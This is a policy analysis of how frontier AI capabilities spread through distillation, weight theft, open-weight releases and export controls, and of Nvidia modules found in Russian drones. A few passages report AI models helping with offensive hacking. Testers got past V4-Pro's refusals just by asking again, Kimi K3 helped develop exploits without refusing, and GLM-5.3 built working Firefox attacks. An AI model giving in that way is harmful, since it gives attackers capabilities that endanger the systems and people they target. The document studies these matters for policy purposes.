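This is about 1% of the computation in V4-Pro's main training run. If the answers cost $25 per million tokens, the whole collection would cost $7.5 million. A laboratory can therefore do the copying even when chips are scarce, but it needs many chips to train the base model that will learn from the answers, and for any reinforcement learning afterwards. Chip controls limit distillation mainly by making that base model weaker.

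### Stealing the weights

A thief needs none of that training. The standard public analysis of how well laboratories could prevent theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND. They sorted attackers into five grades by the people, time and money they could spend, and defined five security levels to match. A laboratory at a given level should be able to stop most attacks from the corresponding grade:

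| Security level | Attacker | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
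| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought that no laboratory could reach SL5 at the time, and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop, so a company that follows every recommendation for SL3 can still lose its weights to a good intelligence service.

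Anthropic has made one of the clearest public claims about its security. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a standard meant to protect the model's weights from criminal groups and other non-state attackers. The standard does not cover attacks by states or sophisticated insiders, so it falls somewhat short of RAND's SL3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend security for models that reach certain capabilities, not to report what the company had achieved. No leading developer is known to claim SL5, so analysts should assume that a determined major state could steal a frontier model's weights.

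One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with 1.6 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1.6 terabytes. A thief could copy it in under four hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, but would need about 15 days at a hundredth of that speed, which gives defenders more time to notice. They have less time if the thief can compress the weights or settles for a smaller model.

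No theft of a leading closed model's weights had been publicly confirmed by early December 2026. In the closest known case, the French company Mistral admitted in January 2024 that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked the weights of an older Mistral model online. The leak shows that a developer's own security isn't enough when partners hold copies. In the same year, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing files, but these concerned Google's AI chips and data centres.

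The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, and a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to use it quietly. A laboratory would still attract suspicion if it suddenly released a model far better than its chips and earlier work could explain. Researchers could then test whether the model behaved unusually like another company's, but they couldn't do this if a military used the stolen model only internally.

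### The control on closed weights

For a few months the United States had a rule on exporting model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, but exempted companies from the United States and its closest allies. The rule did not cover open weights of any size. The Bureau of Industry and Security also meant to leave out closed models less powerful than the best open ones, since a licence can't protect a capability that anyone can download.

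The control never had practical effect, because the Trump administration gave up enforcing the rule two days before its compliance date of 15 May 2025. The control remained in the regulations until the remote access rule removed it in November 2026.

Even a well-enforced control would not have directly prevented theft or distillation, because thieves would not have applied for a licence and distillation uses a model's answers, not its weights. The control could have reduced the risk of theft indirectly by limiting the number of foreign data centres that hold copies of the weights, since each is another place to steal them from.

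Its threshold was also becoming less useful. V4-Pro's main training run took about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold, and CAISI rated the model roughly level with GPT-5. A developer that used DeepSeek's methods and did not publish the weights could have exported a model of that quality without a licence. As methods improved, BIS would have to lower the threshold to avoid missing a growing number of capable models, and it would then have to examine many more developers.

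The US government used another control on closed models in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered even foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic then cut off all users. Officials mainly feared that users could get past the models' safeguards, not that China would copy the weights. They lifted the order on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing it, but The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that they reserved the right to require licences again.

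The June order shows that the department can act against a particular model without a general rule on weights. Suspending access to a model stops people distilling it, but also stops American hospitals, allied governments and every other customer from using it.

### Proposals against distillation

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would require the government to assess extraction campaigns, publish a list of the companies behind them and authorise sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). Sanctions would matter more to firms that do business abroad, such as Alibaba, than to a laboratory that sells mainly in China and publishes its weights for free. The government would need to avoid errors like those in the September advisory, because a company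 on a sanctions list will look for such mistakes in the case against it.

*AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), by the American think tank IAPS, recommends that the government link distillation to chip access and set out specific ways to hold companies accountable. Linking the two makes sense while a laboratory still depends on Nvidia chips, because losing them would hurt it far more than losing its Claude accounts, but it makes less sense once the laboratory can train on Huawei chips.

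The White House has preferred to help companies defend themselves. Kratsios's memorandum promised to share intelligence with American developers, and the September advisory urges them to verify customers' identities and exchange information with each other and with cloud providers. It also suggests giving suspected distillers slightly altered or less useful answers without telling them. Doing this to a legitimate customer would be a serious failure, since the customer might act on bad answers it had paid for.

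In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), Anthropic estimated that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90 to 99%. It also estimates that its filters wrongly block fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic expects the contest to continue and hasn't yet faced a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around the new defences. The 90 to 99% estimate is Anthropic's own and can count only the extraction that the company detects.

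A 99% cut would still leave Alibaba with about 1.5 million of its 151 million exchanges, almost twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1. Those exchanges could teach a student model a great deal if they were well chosen and included full reasoning. But Anthropic's filters particularly target the reasoning, so the exchanges that get through may be much less useful than the ones they stop.

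Rivals can also switch to another company's model. OpenAI said on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and it linked the core group to Moonshot. According to IBTimes UK, The Information later reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models after Anthropic tightened its defences. The report cited anonymous sources, and neither the two laboratories nor OpenAI had confirmed it. But such a switch would be expected if several companies sell similar models and only one guards its models' reasoning closely. Distillers may also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale considers harder to stop than direct collection.

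The defences are therefore most useful when all the leading developers adopt them at about the same time. Even then, they protect new capabilities better than old ones, because nobody can take back the answers that distillers have already collected.

### If the rival lacks chips

A shortage of chips protects a closed model only against some uses. A model with 1.6 trillion weights at one byte each would fit in the memory of 12 of Nvidia's H200s, and two standard eight-chip servers would leave room for the attention cache. Suppose each pair of servers can handle 100 tasks at a time. A state with 160 H200s could run 1,000 tasks at once, which might be plenty for a group of military hackers. The state would need 160,000 chips to run a million tasks at once and have any hope of automating much of its office work.

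Chip controls can therefore limit how widely a small state uses a stolen model, while doing little to prevent the model's most dangerous uses. Securing the weights matters much more for preventing those. A criminal group could rent the servers it needed if the cloud company didn't ask what it was running.

China, by contrast, has 2.8 million H100e of computing power by ChinaTalk's estimate. The estimate is uncertain, but that much would be enough to run a stolen model on a very large scale. Chinese laboratories lack enough good chips in one place to train models as fast as their American rivals, but a stolen model would already be trained. A laboratory could also use it to teach its own model, with full access to the stolen model's reasoning and no danger that the developer would close the laboratory's accounts.

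The advantage from stealing a model is temporary, however. CAISI placed V4-Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. If Chinese models stayed that far behind, stealing the best American model would give China that model's capability about eight months sooner than its current methods would. After that, the stolen copy would be worth little more than a Chinese model, and China would have to steal again unless it had used the time to move ahead. Preventing the theft would therefore delay the capability by about eight months.

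That figure depends on how well the chip controls work. If they slowed Chinese training enough to widen the gap to two years, the same theft would bring the capability forward by two years. Tightening chip controls without improving the security of weights therefore gives China more reason to steal them.

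## Released model weights in foreign militaries, and proposals to restrict them

A rival doesn't have to steal or distil a model if the developer has published its weights. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had adapted published American weights. By 2026 the best weights that anyone could download were Chinese.

### ChatBIT

The researchers described their tool, ChatBIT, in a June 2024 paper. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters that the paper had six authors from three institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). According to The Decoder, the researchers took the version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion weights and trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted ChatBIT to hold conversations and answer questions on military subjects.

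That is a small job. If the average record had 500 tokens, going through all of them once would take:

**6 × 13 billion × 50 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations**

A single H100 working at 400 trillion operations a second would finish the work in under three hours. Any university department with a good server could have done the same, so the paper is better evidence of how easy it is to adapt an open model than of what the PLA was planning.

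EM360Tech's *Chinese researchers used Meta Llama to develop AI model for military use* (2024) reports the paper's claim that ChatBIT beat some models that were nearly 90% as capable as GPT-4. ChatBIT itself is very unlikely to have been almost as good as GPT-4, though a reader could easily take the claim that way. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, Llama 2 13B scores 105 and the original GPT-4 scores 126. Training on 100,000 dialogues can teach a model a subject's vocabulary, but it would hardly close a gap that large.

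Meta said the PLA's use of Llama was unauthorised. Its licence prohibited military use (SiliconANGLE, 2024), but Meta could not disable a copy on a Chinese server. In the same month, Meta changed its policy to let US government agencies use Llama, according to a commentary by RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore.

As far as anyone outside China can tell, ChatBIT was an experiment. The evidence for it is an academic paper, with no evidence that the military bought the tool or that any unit used it.

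Withholding Llama would also have hindered the researchers very little. Alibaba had released Qwen-14B, a model of about the same size, in September 2023, and it scores 112 on Epoch's index. Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, followed in November and scores 117. Both were probably better than Llama 2 13B and were available months before the ChatBIT paper.

### Military demand for Chinese models

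Chinese military buyers have since turned to Chinese models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) shows from procurement documents that the PLA was adopting DeepSeek. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Qwen, according to BusinessWorld. Reuters couldn't verify all the tenders seen by the Jamestown Foundation, which published Cheung and Lau's paper.

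A tender is a request for bids, so it shows that someone in the PLA wanted to buy a system, but not that a supplier delivered one or that it worked. That is still more than the ChatBIT paper showed. A dozen tenders is also a small number for an organisation that publishes thousands. Cheung and Lau found that some powerful institutions in the PLA support using DeepSeek, while others remain sceptical.

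*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the largest public study of PLA requests for proposals, can't settle how far DeepSeek has spread, because the thousands of requests it examined date only from 2023 and 2024, before DeepSeek released R1. The researchers' centre, CSET at Georgetown University, has also looked at later documents. Its report *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, another Chinese AI company. It adds that many of these models, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips.

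The Chinese military (PLA) used to rely on foreign model weights, but the models it uses now are Chinese ones trained on foreign chips. Restricting American open weights would therefore have little effect on the PLA, while restricting chips still affects which models it can choose from.

Better models would not solve some of the PLA's other problems. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the PLA has little combat experience and lacks much of the data it would need for military training. That data includes classified images of weapons and the electromagnetic signatures of radars, which are not published with language models.

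Chinese weights have also spread abroad. The Russian bank T-Bank built its T-pro 2.0 model on Alibaba's Qwen 3, though that is a civilian product. The best evidence of hostile use comes from the security company CrowdStrike. In October 2026, its researchers said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). The hackers may have used DeepSeek's online service, in which case they didn't need the weights.

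### How far open weights trail closed ones

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted the closed model as significantly better if the open model won fewer than 5% of these comparisons.

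This test is generous, because a model can pass it while probably still being worse. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). On the stricter test, it was about five months behind on the day of its release. The scores are uncertain by several points, so it could count as level with Gemini on the generous test.

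The average gap in scores was 8 points. Epoch compares this with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch's estimate of four months would rise to seven or eight, close to CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

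The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each, as described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. V4-Pro was about five months behind.

AISI also ran longer tests on simulated computer networks. One network has about 20 machines, and the attack on it has 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. AISI regards these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and none has active defenders.

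AISI concluded that the gap had narrowed, because it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A later estimate makes this less certain. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model for hacking, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind. The two organisations used different tests, so the gap may not have changed between July and October.

| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
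|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average from January to May | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Nine benchmarks, V4-Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures describe the past, and closed models sometimes improve suddenly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI says its results can't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, the best open model of the summer. The model beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at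 exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser.

### From lag to warning time

A group that can run a model gets a capability, at the latest, soon after someone publishes suitable weights. For an analyst who watches the closed models, the warning time is:

**warning time = open-weight lag + time to set up the model − time to recognise the capability in a closed model**

Suppose a closed model with a dangerous skill comes out in January, testers confirm the skill in February, and a suitable open-weight model follows in July. If a group needs another month to get the open model working, the analyst has six months' warning. If the testers take five months because nobody thought to test for the skill, the analyst has two months' warning.

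A developer can give the government more warning time by testing a model before release and reporting what it found. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so an analyst who waited for a public release would have lost some of that time.

The formula also overestimates the warning time for a group that can get the capability faster another way, such as by bypassing a closed model's safeguards or hiring a skilled hacker.

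### The hardware

The two eight-chip H200 servers that could run a stolen model of 1.6 trillion weights could also run an open model of 2 trillion, leaving 256 gigabytes for the attention cache. At the Hopper generation's average price, the 16 chips would cost about $400,000. Storing each weight in half a byte makes the model slightly worse but lets it fit on one server, whose chips would cost about $200,000.

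Webster (2026) says in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the best models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. A company with many users needs that capacity, but a small group of attackers would not. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated network. A server that handles 1,000 tokens a second would process that many in about 28 hours, which allows roughly 300 attempts a year. The group could also rent the model. AISI estimated that one attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices.

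Smaller models need much less memory. A model with 31 billion weights, compressed in the same way, takes up about 16 gigabytes and runs on a good gaming graphics card. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A group that can wait a year therefore needs almost no hardware that an export control could cover.

### Actors that cannot train their own

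At $2 per GPU-hour, the H800 time for V4-Pro's final training run would cost about $16 million, which many small states could afford. They can't easily buy the experienced team, the earlier experiments or the failed runs, so in practice they have to obtain a model from someone else. Criminal and terrorist groups are in the same position with less money.

Both kinds of actor can also use closed models through an ordinary account, and many do. Published weights give them privacy and lasting access. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, refuse requests and ban users, but it can do none of this when a group runs an open model on its own server. A small state's army can run an open model on an isolated network, where no foreign company can read its questions or cut it off.

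An analyst assessing these actors should ask what the best published model can do for each actor's purpose, and what else the actor needs. For example, an attacker with instructions still needs a way into a guarded building, and a small army with an excellent language model still has to buy missiles.

### Do published weights add to the risk?

A published model adds to the risk only if people can do harm with it that they could not have done with a closed model, a search engine or hired help. A government therefore needs to know both whether an open model can do something dangerous and whether people could do the same thing without it.

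In an October 2026 experiment listed by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 read security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Safeguards did little in other tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. Kimi K3 helped develop exploits without refusing.

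Other results were reassuring, at least when researchers obtained them. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking. The copy was still weaker than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and added little to what existing open models could do. However, OpenAI ran this test itself, and gpt-oss-120b scores 141 on Epoch's index, well below the best open models of 2026. In a mixed assessment, CAISI thought GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release, but it was much less capable than the best closed American models.

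Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend against an attack by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that a system that can stop one attack can stop millions. A critic quoted in the article calls this overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week the way ransomware gangs can. The critic is probably right about hospitals, though a large technology company can often patch its systems quickly.

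Nobody has measured how many attacks would not have happened without open weights. CrowdStrike's evidence from 14 countries shows that attackers find DeepSeek useful, but they might have used another tool if it had not been available. The argument that open weights add a large risk therefore depends mostly on capability tests, whose results have become more worrying as the models have improved.

### No restriction, or a threshold

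In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It judged that there was too little evidence that they added enough risk to justify restrictions, and recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act. The Trump administration went further and encouraged open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. A year later the White House introduced a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of certain closed models. The framework reportedly did not cover open models, according to The Next Web.

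The 2024 advice to "monitor and be ready" was reasonable for the models of that year. But governments can't recall published weights, so a government that waits for proof of harm will restrict only the models released after the harmful one. Closed models reach a dangerous level several months before open ones do, which gives governments time to test the closed models and decide which skills would justify stopping an open release. The advice would be a workable policy only if governments set that limit before open models reach it.

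A limit on training computation would go out of date as methods improve, just as the threshold for closed weights did. By Epoch AI's estimates, Z.ai trained GLM-4.7 in 2025 with about a fifth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4, yet GLM-4.7 scores 19 points higher. A limit on the number of weights has a similar problem, since a developer can stay under it by building a slightly smaller model.

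Testing the dangerous skill itself is better but takes more work. Testers would also have to train the model to misbehave, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because users can do the same after release. Even then, testers might miss something that a more determined user finds later.

### Staged release

A developer can offer a model through its own service for some months before publishing the weights, so that defenders can first use it to find and fix weaknesses. Z.ai did something like this in August 2026, when it reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights.

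If the usual lag is six months, a further three-month delay gives defenders 50% more time. The extra time helps a good deal with flaws that a software company can fix with an update. It helps much less with old industrial equipment that nobody will replace within nine months, and not at all with a skill that has no corresponding fix.

Some developers instead weaken a model before releasing it. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The founder of a Chinese AI safety company told them that removing offensive material from the training data was a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness. A skilled team could probably restore some of the lost ability by training the released model on similar material, but most criminals would find that harder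 than downloading a model that already has the ability.

Both methods fail if another developer publishes an equally good model without waiting or weakening it.

### American open models as rivals to Chinese ones

Another proposal is for the United States to support its own open models so that the world doesn't come to depend on Chinese ones. According to Webster, China currently benefits because its models are part of workflows around the world, Qwen users may buy other services from Alibaba, and people who build on Chinese technology may think better of China. An American alternative of equal quality could reduce these benefits.

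Government support for American open-weight models would do nothing to keep capabilities away from hostile groups, and it could make matters worse. If an American company published weights only two months behind the closed frontier, everyone's lag, including a terrorist group's, would fall to two months. The government could avoid this by supporting American models that match the best Chinese weights but don't exceed them. That may not satisfy users, who usually want the better model, or a company hoping to win users from its competitors.

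American chip controls may also have encouraged the Chinese releases. Webster notes that Chinese developers with few chips struggle to serve their users and train the next model at the same time. If they publish the weights, users can run the model on their own chips. Tighter controls could therefore slow Chinese training while giving laboratories more reason to release the models they do train.

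### What an American limit would achieve

A capability becomes available to everyone when the first developer publishes the weights of a model that has it. Suppose an American company would do this in March and a Chinese company in May. An American ban on publishing weights would then delay public access by two months. If the Chinese company would publish first, the ban would cause no delay.

The second case has been more common recently. Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 on 25 July 2025 that scores 146 on Epoch's index. Eleven days later, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141. Banning gpt-oss-120b would not have lowered the best capability available for download, though it is the smaller of the two models and so easier to run. Meta, whose Llama models started this debate, offered its main model of April 2026, Muse Spark, only through its own service.

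An American limit could still prevent an American company from releasing more capable weights than Chinese developers have. It would also make it easier for Washington to ask Beijing for a similar limit. But its direct effect on warning time depends mostly on what Chinese developers publish, and therefore on the Chinese government.

### Is Beijing restricting releases?

In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for openness and open source, and many people took this as support for publishing weights. Webster thinks they read too much into one line, since Xi also called for security and controllability. That month, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed limits on overseas access in meetings involving Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Yet Beijing let DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish their best models.

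On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters would need a licence for the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

| Condition | What it would cover |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026. The largest took about 2 × 10²⁵. |
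| At least 2 trillion weights | Four models since mid-2024, including Kimi K3 |
| "Global leading" ability | Models in the world's top ten on any of several measures, including how much people use them |

The first is the same number the United States used in its abandoned control on closed weights. The last is so broad that officials could apply it to almost any well-known model.

The draft would also forbid the export of some AI tools that write malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

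However, the ministry says that open releases would get streamlined treatment, such as automatic licences (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*), and that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. A commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, describes the streamlined treatment as immediate approval on filing. Overseas users could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps.

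In early December the controls were still only a proposal, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), but a requirement that companies register exports of the listed technologies before making them took effect as soon as it was announced. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that this includes licensing weights for use abroad and warns that the promised exemptions are not yet in force. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration for open release by 22 October, so releases were getting through the system within a week.

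The Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was showing it could stop the flow of open models but was not doing so. That fits the evidence up to October. In November, Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot weakened their models' hacking skills. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to the proposed rules. Alibaba may also have had a commercial reason, since it earns more when people have to use its own service. ChinaTalk suggests the proposed rules could instead encourage some releases, because companies have reason to publish large models before the rules are final.

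If Beijing stopped open releases, warning times would lengthen only gradually, because everyone would keep Kimi K3 and the other models already published. If the best of these were six months behind the closed frontier when releases stopped, they would be a year behind six months later, provided that closed models kept improving and no developer elsewhere published anything better. An American company with government support for open models would have good reason to publish a better one.

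## Nvidia modules in Russian drones

Russia has put small Nvidia computers, the kind students and hobbyists buy, into attack drones and at least one cruise missile. The computers can recognise objects in camera images without a connection to an operator or data centre. They cost a few hundred dollars each and run software far smaller than a language model, so controls on AI chips and model weights hardly affect them.

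### The evidence from the wreckage

Most of the evidence comes from HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, which takes recovered weapons apart and lists their components on the War & Sanctions website. Ukraine wants tighter sanctions, so it has a reason to draw attention to Western parts. But HUR also publishes photographs and markings, which outsiders can compare with the manufacturers' products.

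The best-documented case is the V2U, a small attack drone that carries about 3 kilograms of explosive. Russia had probably used it since February 2025, according to SMG Conferences' *AI-Enabled Russian Loitering Munition Built on NVIDIA, Sony, Intel Components*, and HUR described it publicly that June. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reports that its computer is a Chinese Leetop A203 built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* lists a Chinese motor, storage drive and rangefinder, along with a Sony image sensor. The drone navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain.

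Bondar (2026) names a different Leetop board, the A603, in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for CSIS. She also reports that the computer runs YOLOv5, a freely available program for finding objects in pictures. Early V2Us had a mobile phone modem, but the ones Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no outside link.

The evidence that the V2U's software chooses its targets comes from the software itself and from how the drones behaved. In May 2025, seven of them reportedly left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and then attacked. Without a link, nobody can steer the drone after launch, but that doesn't prove that its software chooses the target, since older cruise missiles also fly to preset coordinates without further commands.

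Also in June 2025, HUR found a Jetson in a Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran-2. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) also mentions an infrared camera and a radio modem. HUR's entry, *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (War & Sanctions, 2025), identifies the computer as a Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit, a starter kit for building prototypes.

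In August 2026 HUR reported another Jetson in the S-71 Monokhrom, a new air-launched cruise missile. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) quotes the agency as saying only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI.

| Weapon | Nvidia computer | Evidence that software chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| V2U | Jetson Orin | Fairly strong for later versions |
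| Shahed-136, MS series | Jetson Orin Nano | Moderate. HUR says it can match images to stored targets, but it also has a radio link. |
| S-71 Monokhrom | Jetson Orin NX | Weak. It rests on the presence of the module and a camera. |
| Lancet-3 attack drone | Jetson, model not specified | Disputed |

The Lancet shows how easily an analyst can infer too much from a component. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* concluded that the Lancet's Jetson module let it seek and track objects autonomously. But Kyiv Post reports that HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, says operators steer the drone in real time and Russia is still trying to add autonomous targeting.

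The most detailed account of a drone choosing its target concerns an attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three people. Deschide.MD's *Cipuri americane NVIDIA, descoperite în rachetele și dronele rusești*, citing The New York Times, reports that the operators chose only the general area or site, and that the drone's software picked the exact object to hit, probably the propane tanks. The article identifies the drone as a Molniya, a cheap type made of foam and plywood, fitted with a Jetson Orin. Ukrainian specialists recovered the module and could examine its software and stored images because Russia hadn't encrypted it.

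### How much computing a drone needs

A neural network on the onboard computer marks objects of interest in the camera's pictures, and the flight controller steers to keep the object in view. In the simplest arrangement, an operator picks the target and the computer follows it for the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

Bondar says the standard Molniya's software follows a moving patch in the image that stands out from the background, and can't identify the type of vehicle. A more autonomous drone, such as the modified Molniya reported in Zaporizhzhia, also searches for objects that its neural network was trained to recognise.

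Neither job takes much computing. Suppose a small recognition network needs 20 billion operations per picture and the camera takes 30 pictures a second:

**20 billion × 30 = 600 billion operations per second**

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* gives the Orin NX a peak of 157 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The chip can reach that speed only when it can skip half the work. Otherwise its peak is about 78 trillion, and an H100 is about 25 times as fast on the same basis. But the recognition network would use less than 1% of the Orin NX's peak.

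Training the network is also a small job. If a developer used 100,000 pictures and went through them 300 times, at three times the work of simply running the network, the total would be:

**3 × 20 billion × 30 million ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ operations**

One H100 working at 400 trillion operations a second would finish in under an hour and a half, and an ordinary gaming computer could probably do it within days. Collecting and labelling 100,000 useful pictures of military vehicles would take much longer.

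### Why the modules are hard to control

American chip rules apply to performance far above a Jetson's. The rule on rented computing, for example, starts at 12 million units of total processing performance. An Orin NX has about 630 units, and a drone needs only one module, so reaching the limit would take the modules from some 19,000 drones.

The United States and its allies have restricted sales of many electronic components to Russia since 2022. Tom's Hardware describes the Jetson as not export-controlled, which is true for most buyers but misleading about Russia. A shop in Germany can sell a module to a student without a licence, but it can't freely send one to a Russian drone factory. Enforcement therefore depends on knowing who the final user is, which is hard to establish for such a common product.

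The quantities are also tiny for the chip trade. The entry-level module costs $249, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*, so five thousand would cost about $1.2 million, less than the price of fifty H100s. Tom's Hardware guesses that Nvidia sells hundreds of thousands of the stronger Orin NX every year, so a Russian order for a few thousand would be very hard to notice. By contrast, a cluster of 100,000 H100s costs billions of dollars and needs its own building and a large power supply.

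Location checks, which Congress wants for data-centre chips, would not help much either, because a module in a drone never has to go online.

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that Jetson Orin modules are consumer products that it doesn't sell in Russia or design for military use. It said resellers offer many used modules, that "we cannot track products after they are sold", and that it would act against any customer who broke American export controls. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* notes that Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in 2022, a year before it released the module found in the missile.

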